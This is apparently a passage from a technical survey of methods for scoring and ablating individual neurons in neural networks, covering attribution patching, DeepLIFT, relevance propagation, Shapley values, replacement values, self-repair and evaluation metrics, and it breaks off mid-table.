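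Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts, one asking for the country of Barcelona and the other for the country of Beijing. It greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had underrated most. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects. GradDrop was less useful when averaging over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts.

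AtP\* is attribution patching with both fixes. It estimates the effect of swapping one neuron, so it has the same weakness as single ablation when neurons can substitute for each other.

Another way to improve the estimate is to account for curvature. With δ = h_j(x') − h_j(x), the second-order estimate is

effect ≈ δ · ∂F/∂h_j + ½ δ² · ∂²F/∂h_j²

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from curvature in the rest of the network, which was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. They use the ratio of the second term's size to the first's as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose scores were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct.

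The correction reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons measured before the nonlinear function but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after it, which supports Kramár and colleagues' choice. The correction also loses the main advantage of attribution patching, because each component needs its own second-order calculation, which takes two backward passes by Zhang and Wang's count. Actually swapping the neuron takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, so there seems to be little reason to correct a single neuron's score instead.

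### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the baseline input and the actual input, where gradient methods use the slope at one point. Write Δ for the change in a quantity from baseline to input. When a function turns a single value s into y, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns it the multiplier Δy/Δs. When a layer computes a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as gradients,

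m(h_j → F) = Σ_k m(h_j → y_k) · m(y_k → F)

and a neuron's score is

DL_j = Δh_j · m(h_j → F)

DeepLIFT's scores for a layer add up to the change in output between a reference input and the actual input, provided that nothing bypasses the layer. Computing them takes a forward pass on each input and one backward pass. In later work on conductance, Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds on a digit classifier, compared with 564 seconds for conductance with ten steps, though they note that better batching would have narrowed the gap.

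In the two-neuron network, let s = h1 + h2. From baseline to input, s rises from 0 to 2 and F rises from 0 to 1, so the DeepLIFT multiplier is 0.5. Each neuron changes by 1 and therefore scores 0.5, even though the gradient at the input is zero.

The Rescale rule fails on a network that outputs the smaller of two neurons, computed as h1 − max(h1 − h2, 0). If h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, with baselines of zero, the output is 2, and zeroing either neuron reduces it to 0. Yet the Rescale rule attributes all of the output to h2 and none to h1. Integrated gradients along a straight line gives the same result. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and attributes 1 to each neuron.

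DeepLIFT also depends on how a network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. Integrated gradients does not have this problem, so Shrikumar and colleagues did not recommend always using DeepLIFT, even though it was faster and gave strong results.

### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the output value, calls it relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. The basic rule divides the relevance of each neuron k among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum:

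R_j = Σ_k [h_j·w_jk / Σ_i h_i·w_ik] · R_k

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes one forward and one backward pass. It keeps total relevance the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to constant terms. According to the DeepLIFT paper, the original rules give the same scores as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, so any improvement has to come from different rules. One variant adds a small number to the denominator to dampen noise, and another favours positive contributions.

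Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined LRP with attribution patching. Their score is

RelP_j = [h_j(x') − h_j(x)] · ρ_j

where the LRP coefficient ρ_j takes the place of the gradient. RelP needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching. The forward computation is unchanged, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants, or "freezes" them.

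| Part of the network | What the backward pass freezes |
|---|---|
| Normalisation layer | the scale it divides by |
| SiLU, the function x·σ(x) | the factor σ(x) |
| Attention | the attention weights |
| Gate, a product a·b | half of the product |

Freezing a nonlinear function makes it behave like multiplication by a fixed number. This can help with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by σ(x). SiLU's lowest point is at about x = −1.28, where its output is −0.28 and its gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero. With σ(x) frozen at 0.22, x gets a score of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is the whole output.

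The half rule for gates prevents double counting. If a = 2 and b = 3, their product is 6, but gradient times activation gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Freezing half of the product halves both gradients, so each factor gets 3. This matters in models such as Llama, where every MLP neuron is a product of two terms, because relevance flowing back through such a neuron to earlier ones would otherwise double at each gated layer.

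Arora and colleagues preferred RelP to integrated gradients and applied it to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The most striking result from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues is for the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, where RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. That result doesn't measure how well RelP ranks single neurons.

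When attention weights are frozen, a neuron's score omits any effect the neuron has by helping determine which tokens a later layer attends to. A neuron may matter only through this effect, as the depth signal seemed to in the bracket-matching models of Sharma and colleagues. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found smaller gains on attention outputs than elsewhere, and suggest that attention needs more careful rules.

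Relevance scores can also depend on how we write the network. In the two-neuron example, s = 2 and the output is 1. If we write the output as s times a factor of ½ and freeze the factor, each neuron scores 0.5. If we write the same function as 1 − max(1 − s, 0), the max term is zero and passes no relevance back, so each neuron scores 0.

### Reading a neuron's contribution directly

A transformer keeps a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. An MLP neuron adds its activation m_j times a fixed vector v_j to this sum. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a matrix that produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Applying this matrix directly to the neuron's contribution, m_j v_j, shows which tokens it favours without computing gradients.

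Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, score a neuron by how much it raises the log-probability of a chosen token w:

Imp_j = log p(w | x + m_j·v_j) − log p(w | x)

Here x is the running sum just before the MLP adds its output, and p(w | ·) is the probability of w if the model stopped there and read out its answer.

They explain the role of x with a vocabulary of four tokens. Suppose that x alone gives the logits 1, 2, 3 and 4.

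| Logits the neuron adds | Resulting logits | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 0.20 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 5, 6 | 0.64 |

Adding 6 to the first logit may have no more effect than adding 3, because the effect depends on how much the neuron raises that logit relative to the others. It also depends on the rest of the sum. In the second row, the neuron raises the log-probability by 1.81. If x had given logits of 8, 2, 3 and 4, the first token would already have had a probability of 0.97, and the same neuron would have raised the log-probability by only 0.02. A score based on the neuron alone, such as the size of m_j or the rank of w among the tokens that v_j favours, would be the same in both cases. A large m_j may even raise the probability of a competing token.

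Yu and Ananiadou chose log-probability because it rises almost linearly over the first two-thirds of the way from the first layer's input to the final sum. Plain probability rises mostly in the last third, so a score based on it favours neurons in the deepest layers. The method takes one forward pass per sentence and one readout per neuron, and Llama-7B has about 352,000 MLP neurons.

The readout skips all the later layers, so it gives almost no credit to neurons that work by activating other neurons. Yu and Ananiadou call these "query neurons" and find them separately by taking the inner product of an earlier neuron's output vector with the input weights of an important later neuron. In Llama-7B, zeroing 1,000 query neurons per sentence cut the probability of the correct answer by about 95%, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons cut it by about 1%.

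Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, adapted the readout to a concept, such as hate speech. They run the model on example sentences and average the final-layer activations over all tokens and sentences to get a "concept vector". They then feed this vector into the model as though it were the embedding of a single token. At each layer they remove one neuron at a time and read out the result through the final normalisation and the vocabulary matrix. The score adds up the changes over a list T of words that represent the concept:

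NEAT_j = Σ_{t∈T} |log p(t without neuron j) − log p(t)|

Kavuri and colleagues say that this reduces the number of forward passes from neurons times examples to the number of neurons. Their count leaves out the pass over each example that produces the concept vector, and the calculation for each neuron is much shorter than a full pass because it skips the later layers. Skipping those layers means that this method, too, misses query neurons. The score also uses an absolute value, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words can score as high as one that promotes them. Deleting the suppressing neuron to make the model safer would have the opposite effect.

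### Scores built from interventions

We can also build a score out of the interventions themselves. Exhaustive ablation removes each neuron in turn:

Abl_j = F(h) − F(h with neuron j ablated)

Single ablation needs one forward pass per neuron, plus one on the intact network. Kramár and colleagues also tested a method that takes less compute, which patches random subsets of neurons. A neuron's score is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus that of the subsets that do not. The score is accurate when the effects of neurons add up. In the two-neuron network, if each neuron enters a subset with probability p, ablating h1 has an effect only when h2 is also in the subset, so each neuron scores p. As p becomes small, the method approaches single ablation.

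**Neuron Shapley.** Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, borrow a formula from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are working, and let n be the number of neurons. Neuron i scores

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where S ranges over every set of the other neurons and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Put another way, we remove the neurons in a random order, record the damage when neuron i goes, and average over all orders. In the two-neuron network, removing the first neuron does no damage and removing the second costs 1, so each scores 0.5. Neurons that play the same role in every set always receive equal scores. The method uses no gradients, so V can be accuracy or any other measure of performance.

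An exact calculation would require testing every possible set of neurons. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders and stop each one when the damaged network's performance falls below a threshold, which makes the method roughly ten times faster. They also stop sampling neurons that are clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a network with 2,976 filters, this cut the number of samples from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. They estimate that the method takes about as much computation as conductance.

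Shapley values average over sets of every size, so ranking neurons by them can select the wrong neurons for a particular set size. If the example has a third neuron, with F = min(h1 + h2, 1) + 0.1·h3 and h3 = 1, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Removing the two top-ranked neurons, h1 and h2, lowers the output by 1, the most that removing any pair can. Removing only one of them has no effect, while exhaustive ablation correctly selects h3, whose removal lowers the output by 0.1.

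**Learned masks.** A learned mask gives each neuron a number m_j between 0 and 1 and replaces its activation with

m_j·h_j + (1 − m_j)·b_j

where b_j is the ablated value. Gradient descent then adjusts all these numbers together to preserve the behaviour while keeping Σ_j m_j small. Each training step takes a forward and a backward pass, and training may need hundreds or thousands of steps. Because the mask acts on all neurons at once, it can account for neurons that substitute for each other. But it may not have a unique answer. In the two-neuron network, every mask with m1 + m2 = 1 preserves the full output at the same cost, so the starting values may decide which neuron survives. A low m_j then doesn't mean that neuron j is unimportant. Training the mask to destroy the behaviour with as few removals as possible asks a different question, and here the answer would be to remove both neurons.

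The table gives the costs for one input or pair of inputs, and the scores without their signs.

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Each neuron of the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| Exhaustive ablation | 1 per neuron | 0 | 0 |
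| Random subsets | 1 per subset | 0 | p |
| Neuron Shapley | up to 1 per neuron in each order | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learned mask | 1 per training step | 1 per training step | not unique |

### The advantage of scoring by ablation

These last methods have an advantage when the test is also an ablation, because they rank neurons by the same kind of measurement. If the test removes one neuron, on the same inputs and with the same replacement value, no method can beat exhaustive ablation, since its top neuron is by definition the one whose removal does the most damage. A learned mask can be optimised directly for the test result.

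Ghorbani and Zou's comparison of Shapley values with conductance gives Shapley values an advantage. They replaced filters with their average output both to compute Shapley values and to test the rankings, but calculating conductance does not involve this replacement. They used half of the ImageNet validation images for scoring and the other half for testing, which guards against a ranking that works only on particular images but does not remove this advantage.

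If an engineer plans to delete neurons in exactly this way, the match is a good reason to choose such a score. It is weaker evidence that the score identifies the neurons that matter most in general, because a different score might do best with another replacement value. Gradient scores can have a smaller advantage of the same kind when the test replaces activations with the baseline those scores use.

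## How the selected neurons are altered, and why the choice affects the ranking

To ablate a neuron, a researcher replaces its activation with another value, usually zero, an average, or the neuron's activation on a different input. Each choice tests something different, so two researchers can ablate the same neurons in the same model and get different rankings that are both correct.

### What to put in the neuron's place

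Suppose a model's preference for "are" over "is" is the sum of three neurons minus a constant:

F = h1 + h2 + h3 − 9

The first neuron's activation is 5 on any text. The second neuron responds to words about families and the third to plurals. F is 1 after "The parents" and −1 after "The parent". The last three columns show how much F falls on "The parents" when we replace one neuron's activation.

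| Neuron | On "The parents" | Dataset mean | On "The parent" | Drop with zero | Drop with mean | Drop with contrasting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| h3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A different neuron ranks first under each replacement. The model needs h1, since without it F would be −4 and the model would output "is". But h1 contributes the same amount to every sentence, so it can't explain why the model treats these two sentences differently.

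Setting a neuron to zero tests what happens when it is silent. Range-based masking, a narrower variant, zeroes a neuron only when its activation falls within a chosen range. Many inputs silence a ReLU neuron anyway, and Dhamdhere and colleagues produce the same state by setting a filter's bias to minus infinity. For other units, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an earlier objection that zero is an arbitrary point. Zeroing also removes any constant contribution that later layers rely on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a whole attention head or MLP, even an irrelevant one, can therefore disturb relevant components above it. In its experiments, maintaining good performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

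Setting a neuron to its value on the baseline input tests how much of the change in the model's output between the baseline and the actual input depends on that neuron. This value need not be zero, because a network's biases can activate neurons even when the baseline is a black image. The intervention then combines one neuron's response to a black image with every other neuron's response to a photograph, and these responses may be incompatible.

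Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the dataset, so its effect depends on which dataset is used. If every sentence in the dataset were about families, the mean of h2 would be 3 and ablating it would do nothing. The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that equals 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the rest has a mean of 1.

Taking the replacement value from a contrasting input isolates whatever distinguishes that input from the original. The neuron really takes this value on the contrasting input, and the value usually fits well with the other activations because the two sentences share most of their words. But someone has to construct a suitable contrasting input for each original. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also point out that the replacement still depends on the original input and may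 preserve useful information about it. For example, after the swap in the table, h2 still indicates that the sentence is about a family.

### Doubling and scaling

Scaling multiplies an activation by a constant. In a linear model, doubling a neuron's activation raises the output by exactly as much as zeroing it lowers the output, so both give the same ranking. In the two-neuron network F = min(h1 + h2, 1), doubling either neuron or both has no effect because the output has already levelled off. Doubling is therefore a good test of whether a higher activation would strengthen a behaviour, but a poor test of whether the behaviour depends on the neuron. It may also push the activation beyond any value that occurred in training.

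Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take a neuron's activations on an input and on a contrasting input. Let m be their midpoint and Δ the contrasting activation minus the original one. Replacing the original activation with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its original and contrasting values, and −1 sets it to the contrasting value. Three made-up neurons show how much the dose can vary.

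| Original activation | Contrasting activation | Dose from zeroing | Dose from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −3 |

Zeroing the first neuron is the same as swapping in the contrasting value, while zeroing the second moves it three times as far. Zeroing the third moves it away from the contrasting value, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the dataset is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose varied from pair to pair and was large when the two activations were close. A ranking based on zero or mean ablation therefore compares neurons that received different doses.

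### Zeroing a weight row

Eswar and colleagues set a row of a weight matrix and its bias to zero, which makes one output dimension zero for every token of every input. Arora and colleagues instead count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units and can ablate one without the other. Zeroing rows produces an ordinary model file that needs no special code to run.

The effect of zeroing a weight row depends on which matrix the row belongs to. In the gated MLPs of models such as Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, each computed by one weight row. Zeroing either row silences the neuron, and zeroing the other does no further damage. If a ranking places both rows near the bottom, zeroing them can therefore remove two rows while silencing only one neuron. A row of the MLP's output matrix combines the activations of the whole layer into one coordinate of the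 residual stream. Zeroing a row that produces queries changes how strongly tokens attend to one another. Zeroing two equally large sets of rows may thus affect the model in quite different ways.

### One neuron at a time, or several together

Let E_j be the drop in output from zeroing neuron j alone. Dividing it by h_j gives the average slope of the output between zero and the neuron's actual value. This is a finite-difference estimate of the gradient with a step of size h_j. If the output is nearly a straight line over that distance, the average slope is close to the gradient at the input, and

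E_j ≈ h_j · ∂F/∂h_j

The right-hand side is gradient times activation, so a test that zeroes neurons one at a time favours that score. For the same reason, a test that swaps in contrasting values favours attribution patching.

Dhamdhere and colleagues warned about this before giving their own results. For 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters that each method scored highest and ablated them one at a time. The correlation between scores and ablation effects was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation. The 0.92 correlation suggests that the network responds almost linearly to the change made by ablating a single filter. It doesn't show that gradient times activation is better at finding a group of filters on which the prediction depends.

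Ablating neurons together shows what single ablation misses. For two neurons, we can measure their interaction as

I = E_12 − E_1 − E_2

where E_12 is the effect of ablating both. In the two-neuron network, each single effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so I = 1. If the output is instead the product h1·h2, with both neurons equal to 1, ablating either one already removes everything. All three effects are 1 and I = −1. Adding up single effects thus underestimates the importance of neurons that can replace each other and overestimates that of neurons that need each other.

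Even testing every pair of filters in the image network would take about 15 million runs per photograph, so researchers usually remove neurons in the order of the ranking. When Dhamdhere and colleagues did this with conductance, the network changed its answer after they removed an average of 3.7 filters, and only three of the 100 photographs required removing more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the answer for only five photographs. They did not run this comparison for gradient times activation, so it is unclear whether conductance ranks filters better than gradient times activation when the test no longer favours conductance.

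### Later layers compensate

Neurons in later layers may also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example like this: one component adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component reacts by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

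McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading token lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout, an earlier explanation for such compensation, does not explain it here.

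Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text. Later parts of the model compensated for many heads, but the amount varied greatly between heads and tokens. Some of the compensation came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up the remaining contributions. If the correct token has a logit of 20 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%, that adds 0.4, which nearly cancels the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with values from random other text, 99% when it was replaced with the mean, and 100% when it was replaced with zero. Zeroing a helpful head could even raise the correct token's logit.

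Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they give the same figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise treating it as rough. Individual neurons also contribute. In Llama-7B, the most active compensating neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

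Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation isn't a reaction to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength of the signal from these core neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later units, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. If a backup unit switched on after an ablation, a plot of its contribution against signal strength should bend at some point. But 68 units had a reliable slope, and straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted contributions at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, meaning the unit counteracted the core neurons' signal, and did so less as the signal weakened.

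This is good evidence that some self-repair comes from opposition that was already present before the ablation. But it comes from one task and a hand-picked kind of unit, and it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere. Attribution scores perform differently in the test depending on which of the two is present. A gradient takes later layers into account, so in the example of 1 and −0.7, gradient times activation and ablation both give 0.3. A direct readout of the component gives 1, which the ablation test counts as an error even though the component does write that much. A backup that responds only to a large change doesn't affect the gradient at the original input, so in that case the gradient score will be too high.

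Compensation can change the ranking because it doesn't reduce every effect by the same proportion. Rushing and Nanda think the most important components will usually still stand out, because a few matter far more than the rest. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### The objection that the damaged model is a different model

If an ablation puts the network in a state that never occurred during training, the output may degrade sharply for that reason alone, even if the ablated neurons were unimportant.

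In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

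The same can happen inside a network, where an ablation may produce a combination of activations that no input produces. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information that the neuron carried, and only this kind of damage reflects how much the model needed the neuron. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or leaves it with contradictory signals.

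### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the useless features first, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

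Retraining the network after removing pixels avoids testing it on unfamiliar inputs, but as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one that the scores explain. If it does well, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may carry the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses the second possibility by recalculating the scores after each round of removal and retraining, so that a good method can next identify the remaining inputs that carry the same information.

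A retrained network can also learn from the removal itself. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes class information leakage, in which the network predicts the label from the shape of the missing region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the ROAR benchmark also favours blurry maps of pixel scores. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed region. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left accuracy at 71%, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it at 28%.

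ROAR is even less suited to hidden neurons. It trains a new network, and neuron 12 in that network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the old one, whereas the top left pixel is the same input for both. Retraining the altered network from its existing weights would avoid that problem, but the remaining neurons could learn to compensate for the missing ones. This would test whether the network can learn to work without the neurons, which is useful for pruning, but not whether it was using them before.

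### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson leave the network as it is and look for the least disruptive replacement. Their optimal ablation sets a component to the constant a\* that keeps the model's outputs closest, on average, to the original ones:

a\* = argmin_a E[ L(M(x with the component set to a), M(x)) ]

where M is the model and L measures the difference between two outputs. No replacement that ignores the input can do better. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. This covers zero, mean and resample ablation, which takes the value from a random other input. Any extra damage that these cause must be spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the input than they do.

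On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, optimal ablation did much less damage than the other methods. For the median attention head or MLP layer, its damage was 11% of that from zeroing, 18% of that from resample ablation and 33% of that from mean ablation. The ranking of components also depended on the method. The rank correlation with replacement from a contrasting input was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zeroing.

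I find optimal ablation the best of the three replies, because it tests the original network and measures how much of the damage was avoidable. But Li and Janson note that some spoofing may remain, since every possible constant may give the model false information. The best constant also depends on which other components are removed, so each set of removed components needs its own optimisation. The method works only over a varied set of inputs. For a single photograph, the best constant is the activation the neuron already has, so every neuron would appear useless. Optimal ablation therefore can't check scores that explain a single prediction, as conductance scores usually do. It also doesn't solve the problem of neurons that can substitute for each other.

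### Comparing removals of equal size

Eswar and colleagues accept that zeroing rows disrupts the model whichever rows are chosen, and they try to subtract this general effect. They zero the top 30% of rows in one copy of the model and the bottom 30% in another, then take the difference in perplexity. If the general effect is the same in both copies, only the damage due to the choice of rows should remain. Random rankings gave a difference near zero or below it, which supports this reasoning.

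Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a change that adds the same amount to the loss in both copies multiplies both perplexities by the same factor. This widens the gap between them instead of cancelling out. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ranking by average activation gave a gap of about 0.79 million, more than half the 1.40 million for integrated gradients, even though removing its supposedly safe rows had severely damaged the model. Subtracting the losses instead separates the methods much more clearly, with gaps of 1.9 for average activation and 9.6 for integrated gradients.

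Even when removals are equal in size, the shock cancels only if it depends solely on the number of rows removed. Removing rows with large outputs probably disturbs the normalisation more than removing rows with small ones, so a method could do well just by picking large-output rows. Eswar and colleagues partly address this with layer-matched controls, which rule out differences in depth. Equal-sized removals can show that a ranking is better than chance, but not how much of the damage came from losing information.

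### FlyHack: an exhaustive test on connections

A more direct way to study the effect of the replacement value is to ablate each unit in turn with several different values and compare the results with scores built for each value. Dhawan (2026) did this in *FlyHack*, using flyvis, a set of 50 trained models of the fruit fly's visual system. Each model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, wired according to a map of the fly's brain, and was trained to estimate how a scene moves.

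Each of the 604 units in this test is a class of connections from one cell type to another, not a neuron, and all connections in a class share a single strength. In ten of the models, Dhawan removed each class in turn and measured the change in the model's motion output. One stimulus was moving stripes. The other was stripes that swapped light and dark at each step, which reverses the direction of motion in the models' output.

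Dhawan used three replacements for the current that each removal took away from the receiving cells. The zero replacement was no current. The held-out mean was the average current from six other films with different directions of motion. The counterfactual was the current from the other stimulus, substituted frame by frame.

Edge attribution patching is attribution patching applied to connections. For connection j with strength w_j, the score was

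w_j · ∂M/∂w_j − r_j · ∂M/∂x

where M is the reported motion, x is the current into the cells and r_j is the replacement current. The first term estimates the effect of removing the connection, and the second allows for what takes its place. With zero ablation, the second term disappears. The integrated-gradients score scaled all 604 strengths together from zero to their trained values in 20 steps, while fading out the replacement currents.

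The table gives the Spearman correlation between scores and measured effects, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The first number in each cell is for the moving stripes and the second is for the stripes that swapped light and dark.

| Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement used in the ablation | Edge attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
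|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.78, 0.61 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.01 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.39 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.28, −0.03 | 0.22, −0.06 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.64, 0.12 |

When edge attribution patching was tested with the held-out mean as the replacement, the correlation between its scores and the measured effects, averaged over both stimuli, was 0.872 if the scores assumed the same replacement and 0.126 if they assumed zero. The gap remained among connections ranked in the top 100 by measured effect (0.783 versus 0.132), so noise among hundreds of unimportant connections doesn't explain it.

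The mismatch did much less harm to the search for the most important connections. A randomly chosen connection from the true top 20 outscored a randomly chosen connection outside it 93% of the time with mismatched scores and 97% with matched ones. The 20 highest-scoring connections included about 10 of the true top 20 with mismatched scores and 13 with matched ones. The mismatch may have done less harm here because a new reference value can reverse the sign of an effect while leaving it large, as with the third neuron in the table of doses. However, the true top 20 depended on the replacement, and on average only five or six connections were in it for all three replacements.

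Edge attribution patching outperformed integrated gradients on every matched correlation, although it needs far less computation. Part of this advantage is probably an artefact of the test, which ablated one connection at a time, as edge attribution patching assumes, while integrated gradients changed all of them together. The results for the second stimulus are less reliable because six of the ten models responded to it only weakly, and dividing by a small output makes the effects unstable.

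Dhawan then kept only the top-ranked connections, zeroed the rest and tested whether the model still identified the right motion in at least six of eight film clips. The median model needed 320 of the 604 connections with the integrated-gradients ranking, and all 604 with edge attribution patching, the best method in the single-connection test. Even the ranking by true single-connection effects needed 320, so predicting those effects more accurately than integrated gradients did would not have reduced the number.

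Much smaller sets seemed to work when Dhawan replaced each missing current with its average on the same clip. A search found sets with a median of 4.5 connections that passed in 16 of 20 cases. But in 13 of those 16, no path led from the eye's light-sensing cells to the output, so the selected connections could not have carried the visual signal. The information needed to pass came from the averages, which differed from clip to clip.

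## Metrics for the effect of an intervention

Every metric reduces an altered network's behaviour to a number, and a poor attribution method can score well because of what that number leaves out. In Dhawan's fruit fly experiment, for example, some of the connection sets passed without any path from the eye to the output, because the test counted only correct answers.

### Checking the scores themselves

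One approach compares attribution scores with the measured effects of ablating the same neurons. Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores rise exactly linearly with the effects, while Spearman correlation compares only the two rankings. Neither depends on scale, so a method whose scores are all ten times too large can still be perfectly correlated with the effects.

The correlation also depends on which neurons are included. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested each method on the ten filters it ranked highest, so the filters differed between methods. Suppose a network has three important neurons, with ablation effects of 10, 9 and 8, and three trivial ones, with effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A method that picks the trivial neurons and scores them 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 1. A method that picks the important neurons but scores them 8, 10 and 9 has a correlation of −0.5, although it is far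 more useful. Testing every method on all the neurons avoids this problem. But because most neurons have almost no effect, a few large effects can then determine the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation mostly reflects the order of neurons that hardly matter.

Another approach adds up the scores of a set of neurons S and compares the total with the effect of ablating the whole set:

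Error = | Σ_{j∈S} score_j − [F(h) − F(h with S ablated)] |

Shrikumar and colleagues applied this to a digit classifier, ablating the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their baseline values. They used the top class's logit minus the mean logit of all classes as the output. They subtracted the mean because a neuron that raises every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, and they adjusted the scores in the same way.

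Unlike correlation, this error does depend on scale. Completeness of scores guarantees an error of zero only when S is the whole layer. In the two-neuron network F = min(h1 + h2, 1), the choice of set decides which method looks better:

| Neurons ablated | Actual drop | Sum of conductances | Error | Sum of gradient times activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
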